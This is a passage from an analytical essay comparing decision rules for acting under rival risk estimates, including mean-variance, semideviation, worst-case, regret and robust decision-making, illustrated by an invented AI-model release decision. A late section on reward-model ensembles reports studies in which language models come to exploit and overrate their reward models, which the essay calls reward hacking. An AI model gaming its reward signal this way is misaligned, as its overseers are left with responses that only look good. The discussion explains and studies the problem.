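The guarantee covers a smaller range of values as the number of estimates grows. With 101 equally weighted estimates it covers only values up to 0.10, and with 1,000 Monte Carlo draws, only values up to 0.03. Those figures assume the worst pattern, in which one estimate is far above all the rest. If the 1,000 net values followed a bell curve, the highest would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the limit would be about 0.31. With unequal weights, the guaranteed limit is *√(w/(1 − w))*, where *w* is the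 smallest weight, so a very optimistic estimate with a weight of 1% lowers the limit to 0.10.

For a variance penalty, the same steps give

*θ ≤ 1 / (highest net value − average)*

or half that figure for *θ/2*. Maccheroni and colleagues describe the options that satisfy this condition as the ones for which a variance penalty makes economic sense. The limit on *θ* is 0.077 for full release and 0.037 for improved staged release. No single strength is safe for every option, however many estimates there are, because multiplying all the net values by ten divides the limit by ten.

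A violation can be easy to miss because the options may still be ranked correctly. At *θ* = 0.05, improved staged release scores 7.06 and the ordinary version 4.54. But the improved version would score higher, at 7.46, if its net value under the 0.1% estimate were 30.8 instead of 40. The exponential penalty avoids this problem because raising any net value always raises the score. At the same *θ*, it gives the improved version a score of 8.78.

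### Counting only shortfalls

The obvious remedy is to leave the good surprises out. Harry Markowitz, who introduced the variance penalty to investment in 1952, suggested in 1959 replacing the variance with the semivariance, which sets every deviation above the average to zero:

*semivariance = w₁min(0, v₁ − m)² + w₂min(0, v₂ − m)² + w₃min(0, v₃ − m)² + w₄min(0, v₄ − m)²*

For full release only the 4% estimate counts, and the semivariance is 676/4 = 169.

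Using semivariance does not solve the problem, because raising the best net value also raises the average and leaves the other net values further below it. The hospital use increases the semivariance of staged release from 1.69 to 62, and the developer again prefers the option without the hospital use when the penalty is more than 0.14 times the semivariance.

Taking the square root helps. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1997), in *From Stochastic Dominance to Mean–Risk Models*, studied the rule

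*score = average − s × √semivariance*

where the square root is the standard semideviation. They proved that the rule respects dominance for any *s* up to 1. For the hospital example the reason is simple. A gain that raises the average by one unit moves the average at most one unit further from each net value below it, so the semideviation rises by at most one unit as well. With *s* no greater than 1, the penalty cannot grow faster than the average. At *s* = 1, improved staged release scores 13.125 − 7.87 = 5.25, against 3.30 for the original. At *s* = 1.5 the order reverses, to 1.32 against 2.65.

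Ogryczak and Ruszczyński proved the stronger result that a semideviation penalty with *s* up to 1 never ranks an option strictly above one that has second-order stochastic dominance over it. One option has this dominance over another if its average shortfall below any target is no larger, and for at least one target is smaller. Everyone who prefers more to less and dislikes risk then prefers the dominant option. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same theory to compare AI models, and lists how strong various penalties can be while still respecting this order.

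The standard deviation causes problems more because it squares distances from the average than because it counts both sides. If the developer leaves the distances unsquared, those above the average for full release add up to 26, the same as the one distance below it. The two sides always balance when weighted, by the definition of an average. The total absolute deviation is therefore always twice the part below the average, and penalizing both sides at a strength of one half is the same rule as penalizing the lower side at a strength of 1. So for someone who uses absolute distances, whether good surprises should count does not affect any decision. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński show that the one-sided rule is safe up to a strength of 1.

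#### Shortfalls below a fixed target

A fixed target avoids the moving average altogether. The economist Peter Fishburn studied penalties of this kind in 1977. For a target *t* and a power *α*, the shortfall measure is

*w₁max(0, t − v₁)^α + w₂max(0, t − v₂)^α + w₃max(0, t − v₃)^α + w₄max(0, t − v₄)^α*

With *α* = 1, the penalty is the average shortfall below the target, and with *α* = 2, large shortfalls count disproportionately. Improving a net value that is already above the target raises the average and does not change the penalty, so these rules respect dominance however strong the penalty is.

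Zero is a natural target, since it means doing no worse than holding back. With that target and *α* = 1, full release has a shortfall of 20/4 = 5, and neither version of staged release has any. The developer switches from full to ordinary staged release when the penalty strength exceeds 0.28. With a target of 10, both options fall short under some estimates, and the developer switches at 0.67. The developer has to be able to defend the target, and a regulator might set a different one. A target of zero also assumes that holding back is harmless, which is disputable.

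#### Capping the good surprises

Maccheroni and colleagues instead kept the variance penalty wherever it behaves well and changed it as little as possible elsewhere. Their rule, monotone mean-variance, lowers every net value above a cap to the cap, and then subtracts the usual penalty:

*score = average of capped values − θ/2 × variance of capped values*

The cap is set *1/θ* above the average of the capped values. If the highest net value is less than *1/θ* above the average, no cap is needed. At *θ* = 0.05, the cap for improved staged release is 30.8, which gives a score of 7.46, the same score the ordinary formula reaches before it begins to fall. Full release needs no cap, so its score stays at 0.11.

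Raising a net value that is already above the cap makes no difference, so the developer would be indifferent between a hospital use that brings the net value to 31 and one that brings it to 4,000. In *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024), Wang, Chen and colleagues object that a rational person who faced the choice repeatedly would take the better option every time.

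In the reweighting form of the rule, the imagined opponent can reduce a favourable estimate's weight to zero. Wang and colleagues fix this by requiring that some fraction *ζ* of each weight remain. Every extra unit of net value under estimate *i* then adds at least *ζwᵢ* to the score. With *ζ* = 0.2 and *θ* = 0.05, improved staged release scores 8.05, and each further unit under the 0.1% estimate adds 0.05. The fix adds another number to choose, *ζ*.

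#### Averaging the worst part

Expected shortfall is the average over the worst share of cases. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* notes that banking regulators use it as the standard measure of market risk. *Uncertainty-Aware Strategies* (Buehler, Horvath and colleagues, 2025) applies it across rival estimates of how asset prices behave, and a developer could likewise apply it across risk estimates. Over the worst half of the ensemble, full release averages (10 − 20)/2 = −5. Ordinary and improved staged release both average (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5, because the improvement is only in the half that the measure excludes.

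Mixing expected shortfall with the ordinary average breaks the tie. With equal weight on each, the improved option scores 8.31 and the original 4.05. Another approach is to compare expected shortfall at several shares of the worst cases. *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018) explains that expected shortfall characterizes second-order dominance, in which one option is at least as good as another if its average over the worst cases is at least as high for every share, from the smallest up to the whole ensemble. Improved staged release passes this test against the original. Neither full release nor ordinary staged release passes it against the other, because full release has a lower average over the worst quarter of cases (−20 compared with 2) but a higher overall average. Risk-averse people can therefore reasonably disagree about those two options.

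The order of calculation matters. A developer might work out the expected shortfall of the outcomes under each risk estimate and then average the four results. *A unified decision model* proves that this works against ambiguity aversion. In the invented example, full release averages −80 over the worst 1% of outcomes under the 0.1% estimate, −480 under the 0.5% estimate, and −980 under each of the other two. These figures average −630. If all the analysts had said 1.4%, the figure would have been −980, so disagreement makes the release look safer. Once the chance of catastrophe reaches 1%, the worst 1% of outcomes consists entirely of catastrophe, so the 4% estimate can't lower the figure any further.

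Applied across the estimates, the rules give these scores:

| Rule | Full release | Staged release | Improved staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average only | 6 | 4.6 | 13.125 |
| Standard deviation, *k* = 1 | −9.35 | 3.07 | −2.45 |
| Standard semideviation, *s* = 1 | −7 | 3.30 | 5.25 |
| Average shortfall below zero, strength 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 13.125 |
| Monotone mean-variance, *θ* = 0.05 | 0.11 | 4.54 | 7.46 |
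| Expected shortfall, worst half | −5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Only the standard deviation ranks the improved version below the original. The semideviation still penalises good surprises, since the hospital use adds 8.5 units to the average but only about 2 to the score. A developer who wants to give large benefits full credit needs to measure shortfalls from a fixed target instead of from the average.

### Prudence

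People who worry about catastrophe often say that they dislike variance when they mean something more specific. Consider two options, each with four equally weighted net values:

| Net values | Average | Standard deviation | Standard semideviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 6, 0, 0 | 5 | 5.74 | 3.54 |
| 10, 10, 4, −4 | 5 | 5.74 | 4.53 |

Both options start from an even chance of 10 or 0 and add an unavoidable swing of 4 up or down. The upper option adds the swing to the good outcome of 10, and the lower one adds it to the bad outcome of 0. Someone who cares only about the average and the variance is indifferent between them. Economists call a person prudent if she prefers the upper option, because she can bear extra uncertainty more easily when she is better off.

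Dislike of variance comes from a utility curve whose slope falls as results improve. Prudence requires that the slope fall more and more slowly, so that the curve bends most sharply among the bad results. In the series expansion behind the variance penalty, the next term is

*u‴/6 × average cubed deviation*

where *u‴*, the third derivative of the utility curve, is positive for a prudent person. The average cubed deviation is +120 for the upper option and −120 for the lower one. Quadratic utility has a third derivative of zero, so a person can dislike variance without being prudent. The reverse is also possible, since even someone who enjoys gambling may prefer to gamble when she is ahead.

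The same distinction applies to φ, the curve that expresses dislike of disagreement. The exponential version is prudent, and at *θ* = 0.05 it gives the two options scores of 4.23 and 4.13, while the variance version gives both 4.18. A developer mainly concerned about a long tail of bad estimates therefore has a reason to use the exponential penalty even when a variance penalty would be mild enough to respect dominance. A below-target penalty with *α* = 2 is also prudent, because its curve is straight above the target and bends only below it.

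### Reasons to count both sides

The best argument for a symmetric penalty is that very large benefit estimates are often the least reliable part of an assessment. The person who estimates that the hospital use is worth 34.1 units may work for the developer, and an unusually favourable number may be a mistake or an exaggeration meant to promote the model.

This is a good reason to doubt the number, but lowering the number deals with that doubt better than a standard deviation penalty does. Suppose the developer thinks the hospital use has only a one in ten chance of working, even if the 0.1% estimate is right about the danger. The net value under that estimate is then 9.31 instead of 40, and the average is 5.45. Even if the hospital use has no chance of working, the average is still 4.6, as it was before that use was included. If the claim is so implausible that it discredits everything else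 in the 0.1% estimate, the developer can drop that estimate, and ordinary staged release still averages 4.17. No amount of doubt about the benefit justifies the −2.45 that the penalty produces, because the penalty is calculated from the full 40 and treats that high value as a danger.

With only four estimates, a one-sided measure may rest on a single one, as it does for full release. The standard deviation uses all four, which is an argument for it, but for full release it depends almost as heavily on that estimate. If the most pessimistic analyst had said 3% instead of 4%, the semideviation would have fallen by 29%, from 13 to 9.25, and the standard deviation by 27%, from 15.35 to 11.15.

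The argument is a little stronger for large ensembles with symmetrical errors. If the net values were a large random sample from a bell curve, a developer using the semivariance around the sample's own average would need about 23% more estimates to measure the spread as precisely as with the ordinary variance. With a fixed target at the centre of the curve, the developer would need two and a half times as many as with the ordinary variance. This is a real drawback of fixed targets, although a Monte Carlo simulation can easily supply thousands of draws.

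Finally, symmetric and one-sided penalties often agree. If an option's net values are spread symmetrically around their average, its semivariance is exactly half its variance. The two penalties then rank all such options alike, once the developer multiplies the strength by √2. Johnstone and Lindley describe a related case. When every option's payoffs follow a bell curve and the utility curve is exponential, the average minus a multiple of the variance is exactly the right score.

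In the invented example, the choice between full and ordinary staged release does not depend on this dispute either, even though the estimates are far from symmetrical. The net values of the two options have the same lopsided pattern, ten times larger for full release, so the semideviation is 85% of the standard deviation for both. Penalising the semideviation instead of the standard deviation only changes the penalty weight at which the choice switches, from *k* = 0.10 to *s* = 0.12.

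Pease and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Playing It Safe*, give a test of how far this agreement extends. They call one action safer than another if any increase in the decision-maker's risk aversion can only widen the range of beliefs under which she prefers it. To apply the test here, pair each estimate under which staged release is better with each estimate under which full release is better. Staged release is safer if, in every pair, its two net values lie between those of full release. Staged release is better only under the 4% estimate, where it is worth 2 and full release −20. Where full release is better, it is worth between 10 and 19 and staged release between 5 and 5.9, so the condition holds for every pair. A developer with a smooth ambiguity rule who becomes more averse to disagreement will therefore never move from staged to full release, whatever its weights and the exact shape of its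 φ.

Improved staged release fails the test against full release, because its value of 40 is higher than any value full release offers. The form of the penalty matters for options like this, whose good and bad surprises follow a different pattern. A programme to strengthen cyber defences is a more realistic example, since it would be worth most if the danger turned out to be high. Suppose its net values under the four estimates were 3.3, 3.7, 4.2 and 7.2. These are the net values of ordinary staged release reflected around their average, so the average is again 4.6 and the standard deviation 1.535. A symmetric penalty ranks the programme and ordinary staged release equally. At *s* = 1, the semideviation penalty ranks the programme higher, by 3.78 to 3.30, because the programme's one large surprise is a good one. That ranking seems right for a developer worried about catastrophe.

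### Counting harm twice

One-sided penalties can give harm too much weight, because the developer may already have given it extra weight when it put a value on the catastrophe. Suppose the developer already counts the loss of 1,000 units as 2,000, and then adds a penalty of strength 1 on shortfalls below zero. With neither adjustment, the 4% estimate contributes −5 to the average for full release. Doubling the loss alone makes this −15. The penalty alone makes it −10, because subtracting shortfalls at strength 1 counts every unit below zero twice. Both together make it −30, six times the original figure.

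A symmetric penalty has this problem too, because it grows when the developer doubles the loss. But a one-sided penalty puts all its weight on the unfavourable estimates, which the larger loss has already made worse.

Whether this is double counting depends on why the developer doubled the loss. If the original 1,000 covered only property damage and the developer doubled it to account for deaths, it would use 2,000 even if all four analysts agreed on 1.4%. A penalty for disagreement then addresses a separate concern. If the developer instead doubled the loss as a margin in case the 4% estimate is right, the larger loss is already a penalty for disagreement, and a rather poor one, since it would apply even if the analysts agreed. Such a developer should put the loss back to 1,000 before adding a one-sided penalty.

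## Worst-case and regret rules, and tests of the rules against each other

Every penalty described so far uses the developer's weights, which may be arbitrary. Several other rules avoid this problem by using no weights. Heal and Millner (2015) recommend a related approach for climate policy, in which analysts keep probabilities of different quality apart instead of combining them into one distribution.

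### Rules that need no weights

The worst-case rule, or maximin, scores each option by its lowest net value in the ensemble and selects the option with the highest score. Full release scores −20, staged release 2 and holding back 0, so the rule selects staged release. Gains that leave an option's lowest value unchanged do not affect its score, so staged release still scores 2 even though the hospital use raised its value to 40 under the 0.1% estimate.

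Savage proposed another rule in 1951, a few years before he published his axioms. It compares options by regret, which is how much an option falls short of the best option under the same estimate:

| Chance of catastrophe | Best option and its net value | Regret: full release | Regret: staged release | Regret: holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Full release, 19 | 0 | 13.1 | 19 |
| 0.5% | Full release, 15 | 0 | 9.5 | 15 |
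| 1% | Full release, 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 4% | Staged release, 2 | 22 | 0 | 2 |
| **Greatest regret** | | **22** | **13.1** | **19** |

The minimax regret rule selects the option whose greatest regret is smallest, which is staged release again.

A third rule, which economists call satisficing, Herbert Simon's term, is to look for a result that is good enough. The developer sets a minimum net value and picks the option that meets it under the most estimates. The choice depends heavily on the minimum. If it is 2, staged release meets it under all four estimates, full release under three and holding back under none. If it is 5, full and staged release each meet it under three. If it is 10, full release meets it under three and the other options under none. The rule also doesn't account for how far an option falls below the minimum. Full release would meet a minimum of 2 under three estimates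 even if its value under the fourth were −20,000.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested mixing the worst case with the best:

*score = h × lowest net value + (1 − h) × highest net value*

In the Hurwicz rule, *h* expresses the developer's pessimism. Full release scores 19 − 39*h* and staged release scores 5.9 − 3.9*h*, so the developer chooses staged release when *h* is above 0.37. The *rapid.robustness.metrics package* documentation uses a default of 0.5, which gives full release a score of −0.5 and staged release 3.95. The rule uses only the lowest and highest risk estimates, so the scores would stay the same if the 0.5% and 1% estimates both rose to 4%.

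Three of these rules have an advantage when analysts copy each other. A second copy of the 4% estimate changed the expected-value rule's recommendation, but it cannot change the lowest value, the highest value or the greatest regret. It can change a satisficing count, because counting estimates gives each one equal weight.

### The most extreme estimate

The usual objection to the worst-case rule is that its choice depends only on the most extreme estimate. In the example, the rule selects full release if the highest estimate is below 1.56%, staged release if it is between 1.56% and 6%, and holding back if it is above 6%, whatever the other three estimates are.

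Suppose one more analyst puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Under the worst estimate, full release is then worth −180, staged release −14 and holding back 0, so a developer following the worst-case rule holds back. It would do so even if it thought there was only one chance in 10,000 that this analyst was right. The developer can avoid this by leaving the analyst out of the ensemble, but then the release decision depends on whom it includes, as it previously depended on the weights.

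Minimax regret is less sensitive to the extra analyst. The greatest regrets become 180 for full release, 14 for staged release and 19 for holding back, so the rule still selects staged release. It counts the 19 units that holding back would still give up if the 0.1% estimate were right. The rule would select holding back only if the highest estimate exceeded 25%.

| Rule | Choice with four estimates | Choice with the 20% estimate added |
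|---|---|---|
| Highest average, equal weights | Full release | Staged release |
| Worst case | Staged release | Holding back |
| Minimax regret | Staged release | Staged release |
| Hurwicz, *h* = 0.5 | Staged release | Holding back |
| At least 2 units under the most estimates | Staged release | Staged release |

But minimax regret also has a defect, because adding an option that the developer rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose that, under the original four estimates, someone proposes an open release, which lets anybody download and modify the AI model. It would bring 40 units of benefit and five times the danger of full release, so its net values are 35, 15, −10 and −160. The greatest regret of open release is 162, so the developer rejects it. However, open release is now the best option under the 0.1% estimate, which raises the greatest regret of staged release from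 13.1 to 29.1. The greatest regret of full release is still 22, so the developer switches from staged to full release. Anyone who can add proposals to the list can therefore manipulate the decision, even with a proposal that the developer will reject.

### A set of weights

In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility, a rule that lies between averaging and the worst case. The decision-maker takes a set of probability distributions that she considers reasonable, calculates an option's expected utility under each, and scores the option by the lowest. The rule explains why people in Ellsberg's one-urn experiment prefer to bet on red rather than black. A bet on black has a lowest expected value of zero, while a bet on red has an expected value of a third of the prize under every distribution.

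For a release, each distribution in the set can be one way of weighting the four estimates. The rule is the expected-value rule if the set contains only the equal weights, and the worst-case rule if the set contains every possible weighting. Another choice of set gives the limited worst cases behind the standard-deviation penalty.

Suppose the developer insists only that every estimate deserve a weight of at least 15%. The least favourable weighting gives 55% to the 4% estimate and 15% to each of the others, so full release scores −4.4 and staged release 3.56. With a minimum weight *f*, the score works out as

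*4f × average + (1 − 4f) × lowest net value*

In the example, the two options score equally at *f* = 23.5%. The average then counts for 94% of the score and the worst case for 6%, so even slight doubt about the equal weights is enough for the rule to select staged release.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms, one of which requires that a mixture of two equally good options be at least as good as either. The developer who would rather toss a coin than pick one of two equally good options satisfies this axiom but violates Harsanyi's assumptions. Whether people accept the axiom will depend on whether they see the coin toss as sensible hedging or as absurd, and the theorem does not resolve that disagreement.

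Using a set of weights reduces the objection about extreme estimates but doesn't remove it. Suppose the developer allows the 20% estimate any weight from zero up to some limit, and divides the rest equally among the original four estimates. With a limit of 0.5%, full release scores 5.07 and staged release 4.51. With a limit of 2%, full release falls to 2.28 and staged release only to 4.23. The developer no longer has to choose an exact weight for the 20% estimate, but it has to choose a limit, and it has no better evidence for the limit than it had for the weight.

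The developer also needs to specify whether "worst case" means the lowest net value under any estimate or the worst outcome that could actually happen. The rules above compare net values, which already allow for the probability of catastrophe under each estimate. If the developer compares worst outcomes instead, full release is worth 20 − 1,000 = −980. If restrictions make the same catastrophe less likely but no smaller, staged release is worth 6 − 1,000 = −994. This version selects holding back but ranks full release above staged release, because it ignores the fact that staged release makes the catastrophe ten times less likely. It seems a poor guide to any decision in which some chance of disaster remains.

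### Robust decision-making

Robert Lempert and other researchers, many of them at the US research institute RAND, developed robust decision-making, a method that relies less on choosing the right formula. Analysts start with a few proposed options and test each one in many scenarios, usually on a computer, to find the conditions under which it fails to meet some minimum. They then revise the option to deal with those conditions and test it again.

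Take staged release, and suppose the developer is unsure how well the restrictions will work. They might leave 10%, 25% or 50% of the danger of full release. With four estimates of the danger, that gives 12 scenarios:

| Chance of catastrophe under full release | 10% of danger remains | 25% remains | 50% remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.9 | 5.75 | 5.5 |
| 0.5% | 5.5 | 4.75 | 3.5 |
| 1% | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
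| 4% | 2.0 | −4.0 | −14.0 |

Staged release is worse than holding back only in the two scenarios that combine a high danger with leaky restrictions. Suppose engineers could add a second layer of restrictions that reduces the benefit by 1 unit but keeps the remaining danger at 10% even when the first layer leaks. The revised option is worth 4.9, 4.5, 4 and 1 under the four estimates, so it is no longer worse than holding back in any scenario in the table. The developer gives up a unit of benefit in the scenarios where the first layer would have been enough.

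Maximising a formula could not have produced the revised option, because a formula can only rank the options it is given. Robust decision-making also reverses the usual order of work. Conventional analysts settle on probabilities and then look for the best option, whereas analysts using Lempert's approach start with an option and look for the conditions under which it would be a mistake. People who disagree about the probabilities may still agree on what those conditions are, and may then find that they disagree about the likelihood of only one or two.

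The method still requires judgement to choose the scenarios, define failure and decide when to stop revising. It usually leaves a few options with different strengths, and the developer needs some way to choose between them. It may also make the developer overconfident, because analysts who revise an option until it passes every scenario on their list learn little about scenarios that are not on it.

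### A lake with an unknown tipping point

*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) compared this kind of approach with expected utility and the precautionary principle. In its simulation, a town earns money from activities that pollute a lake with phosphorus. If the concentration passes a tipping point, the lake turns murky and may not recover. The town does not know where the tipping point is.

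ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university exercise, sets out the calculation and reruns part of it. Each year the lake keeps 20% of its phosphorus and receives more from nature and from the town:

*next concentration = 0.2 × current concentration + natural inflow + town's pollution*

Above the tipping point, the lake bed releases a further 0.25 a year. The town gains 1 unit of value for each unit of pollution it allows but loses 10 units for every year the lake is murky. It chooses a starting level of pollution, a maximum yearly increase and a safety margin. It gets better information about the tipping point as the concentration approaches it.

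The town's scientists think that the tipping point is probably near 0.8 and almost certainly between 0.3 and 0.9. If the town trusts them completely, its best plan starts with pollution of 0.31 a year. With an average natural inflow of 0.1, the lake's phosphorus concentration would then settle at about 0.51. That is safe if the tipping point is 0.9, but if it is 0.3, the lake tips, and phosphorus from the lake bed then keeps the concentration at about 0.44, practically for good, even if the town stops polluting.

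The exercise compares this plan with a very cautious one that starts at 0.01:

| True tipping point | Value of the best-guess plan | Value of the cautious plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.3 |
| 0.3 | −310.8 | −17.4 |

Compared with the best-guess plan, the cautious plan leaves the town 8 units worse off if the scientists' evidence is sound and 293 units better off if the tipping point is at the bottom of the range. If these were the only two possibilities, the best-guess plan would be worth choosing only if the town thought the higher tipping point was at least 37 times as likely as the lower one.

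The expected-value rule leads to the same choice if the town gives the lower tipping point a weight of 3%. The lake example is therefore stronger evidence against trusting one best guess than against averaging. A developer who gives a high risk estimate a small but honest weight already avoids much of what goes wrong in the town. Someone who prefers robust methods can reply that people seldom know whether such a weight should be 1% or 3%, and in the lake example those two weights lead to opposite choices.

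Lempert and Collins tried three ways of being robust. The first gives up some of the best possible performance to depend less on assumptions, the second seeks acceptable results over a wide range of futures, and the third keeps options open. All three led to similar strategies. They found that robust strategies may be preferable to optimal ones when uncertainty is deep enough and the town has a rich enough set of options. This is more encouraging for a developer that can vary who gets access and which capabilities they get than for one that can only choose whether to release the model.

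ENGS 199.20 describes the measure for the first approach as a mixture of a strategy's expected regret under the best guess and its regret under the worst beliefs. In the invented example, full release has an average regret of 5.5 and a greatest regret of 22, while staged release has an average of 6.9 and a greatest of 13.1. Under this measure, the developer switches to staged release once the greatest regret gets more than 14% of the weight. In *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) also look for strategies that accept a small average loss in return for a large gain in the worst cases. Staged release fits that description well, since it gives up 1.4 units on average and gains 22 in the worst case.

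The instructor could not fully reproduce the original lake results, partly because of apparent misprints in the paper, and read the settings of the cautious plan off a graph. So the general pattern is more trustworthy than the exact odds of 37 to 1. The pattern also agrees with earlier work by Peterson, Carpenter and Brock, who showed in a 2003 paper that people who maximise expected utility can make a lake collapse periodically when they are uncertain about its tipping point (cited in the reading list *The Lake Problem*).

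### When the rules rank options differently

The lake shows how one optimal plan can fail. It doesn't show how often the rules disagree in more ordinary problems. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, measured this for ten rules, using three water-management problems:

- 72 plans for expanding the water supply of southern Adelaide in Australia, each under 125 scenarios
- 19 policies for operating Lake Como in Italy, each under 28 scenarios
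- 11 flood-protection plans for an imaginary stretch of river based on the Rhine delta, each under 3,000 scenarios

For every pair of rules, they calculated the percentage of pairs of plans that both rules put in the same order:

| Rules compared | Adelaide: supply | Como: flooding | Como: irrigation | Rhine: damage | Rhine: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average and mean-variance | 100% | 96% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
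| Average and minimax regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Average and worst case | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Worst case and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Average and shortfall below the median | 67% | 92% | 11% | 87% | 78% |

Of these tests, the one in the first row comes closest to directly comparing the expected-value rule with a spread penalty, and the two almost always agree. The penalty can still matter, because agreement depends on how strong it is. In the invented example, a standard-deviation penalty agrees with the average on all three pairs of options at *k* = 0.05, on two at *k* = 0.2, and on only one at *k* = 0.5. Even rules that agree on 95% of pairs of plans can lead to different choices if the remaining 5% include the pair made up of the two best plans.

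The worst-case rule did badly in Adelaide because many plans had a reliability of zero in the worst scenario, meaning that supply did not meet demand in any year. The rule therefore ranked those plans equally, however well they did in the other scenarios. Something similar could happen with AI if one estimate were so pessimistic that every form of release looked equally disastrous.

Agreement was lowest for the rule in the last row, which takes the worse half of the scenarios and adds up how far a plan falls below its own median. Unlike the semideviation rule discussed earlier, which is also one-sided, it does not start from the average, so a plan that performs equally badly in every scenario gets a perfect score. In the invented example it would always favour holding back, because the value of holding back never varies. A measure of spread is a bad rule when used alone, and the 11% for irrigation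 at Lake Como is probably fair evidence of that.

McPhail and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing each rule into three steps. A rule may convert results into regrets or into passes and failures, then it selects which scenarios to count, and finally it combines the remaining values into one number. The last step made the most difference. Rules also tend to agree when one option is better than another in nearly every scenario. However, a standard-deviation penalty with *k* = 1 ranks improved staged release below the ordinary version, even though the improved version is never worse. McPhail and colleagues' claim that every rule gives the same ranking if one option is always ahead is therefore too strong.

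Climate policy gives a better idea of how much is at stake when the rules do part. Drouet, Bosetti and Tavoni (2015), in *Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report*, asked how much carbon dioxide the world should emit between 2010 and 2100. They combined two kinds of economic model, two classes of climate model and three ways of relating warming to damage, which makes 12 rival accounts. They then applied three rules:

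- average over all the accounts, with equal weights
- judge each carbon budget by its expected result under the most pessimistic account
- judge each budget by the worst single outcome under any account

The recommended carbon budgets differed between rules by 500 to almost 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 0.25 to 1 °C of warming. The choice of rule mattered as much as how future benefits were discounted, which economists have debated for far longer. Averaging never produced a budget consistent with the 2 °C target, but some other combinations of rules and assumptions did.

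Caution about which account was right made the recommended policy much stricter, while ordinary risk aversion had a fairly small effect that varied in direction. Most of the disagreement was about how much damage warming causes, which is the least understood part. The ransomware estimates similarly differed most on the number of attackers and the damage.

The third rule never recommended a lenient policy or one of the very strictest. Strict budgets can also have bad outcomes, because cutting emissions may be extremely expensive. In the invented example, by contrast, holding back is worth zero under every estimate. Suppose it were worth −15 under the 20% estimate, because defenders would lack a tool they badly needed. The worst-case rule would then select staged release, whose worst case is −14. A developer who applies a worst-case rule only to the dangers of release is therefore assuming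 that holding back does no harm.

None of these studies can show which rule leads to better results. McPhail and Drouet and their colleagues measured how much the rules' recommendations differ, but nobody yet knows which scenario will happen. The lake simulation comes closer to a test of the rules because its designers set the true tipping point, but which rule does best depends on the tipping points they try.

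### Ensembles of reward models

Machine learning offers a test with something closer to a right answer. A reward model is a program that predicts how people would rate an AI system's responses. Developers train language models to get high scores from it, and the language models come to produce responses that it overrates. This is the optimizer's curse with a vast number of options.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores of several reward models: the average (the expected-value rule), the lowest score (the worst-case rule), and the average minus a multiple of the variance (a spread penalty). As the title indicates, ensembles helped. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) reaches a more guarded conclusion in its subtitle, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

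A spread penalty helps against errors only if the estimates disagree more where they are wrong. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg tested this condition in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (October 2026). They trained five programs, each on a separate set of questions, to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They then tested the programs on 37,614 new comparisons, using another language model to judge which answer was better.

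The five programs' average prediction was wrong more often when the programs disagreed more. It was right 92.0% of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the least variance between programs, and accuracy fell steadily to 59.4% in the tenth with the most. But a randomly chosen wrong prediction had higher variance than a randomly chosen right one only 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The tenth with the most variance contained about a sixth of all the errors, so most errors occurred where the programs disagreed less.

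Formenti and colleagues also trained a pair of language models to play a game. One writes an answer that should leave the five programs in agreement, and the other looks for a rival answer that makes them disagree. They set a disagreement threshold that a tenth of comparisons exceeded before this training and a third exceeded afterwards. Of the comparisons above the threshold, about 44% were wrong before training and 30% afterwards. The error rate at the same level of disagreement can therefore differ considerably depending on where the comparisons come from. Half of the errors after training were still below the threshold.

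These are small language models, and an error here means only a difference from the artificial judge. The result is still decent evidence that disagreement contains some information about error. It would justify some caution about a release when estimates differ widely, but it doesn't justify relaxing when they agree.

The link is probably weaker for risk estimates. The five programs learned from separate questions, whereas risk analysts often share data and assumptions. Formenti and colleagues could count errors over thousands of cases. A developer has a handful of estimates and no record of catastrophes to compare them with, so it can't check whether its ensemble would do better or worse than 67%. There is also no particular reason to expect a penalty strength that worked well for reward models to be right for a release.

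The optimization pressure that makes ensembles useful in training is also weaker in a release decision. Training can test an enormous number of answers and reinforce the ones that the evaluators overrate, while a developer choosing between full release, staged release and holding back has few chances to pick an option because of an error. But a developer that keeps adjusting a release plan until the risk estimates look acceptable is also searching for a good score, and some of the improvement in the estimates will come from dangers the analysts have missed.

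## How the rules value delay, trials and new evidence

Before deciding whether to release an AI model widely, a developer can run more tests or release it to a few users and watch what happens. The decision rules differ a lot in how much value they assign to that evidence.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose a test could reveal which of the four risk estimates is right. The developer would then choose full release under the three lower estimates and staged release under the 4% estimate, for net values of 19, 15, 10 and 2. These average 11.5, compared with 6 for full release without the test, so the test is worth 5.5 units to a developer who follows the expected-value rule. Decision theorists call this amount the value of information. The test has value only because its result could change the decision. If the highest estimate were 1.5% instead of 4%, full release would be best under all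 four estimates, and the test would be worth nothing.

A developer who penalizes spread has to account for how acting on the test's answer makes results vary. The four values above have a standard deviation of 6.34, so at *k* = 0.5 the test followed by the best choice scores 8.33. Without the test, the developer would choose staged release, which scores 3.83. The test is therefore worth about 4.5 units to this developer, one unit less than to a developer who ignores spread.

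| Rule | Most the developer would pay for the test |
|---|---|
| Expected value | 5.5 |
| Standard deviation, *k* = 0.1 | 6.4 |
| Standard deviation, *k* = 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Worst case | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 13.1 |

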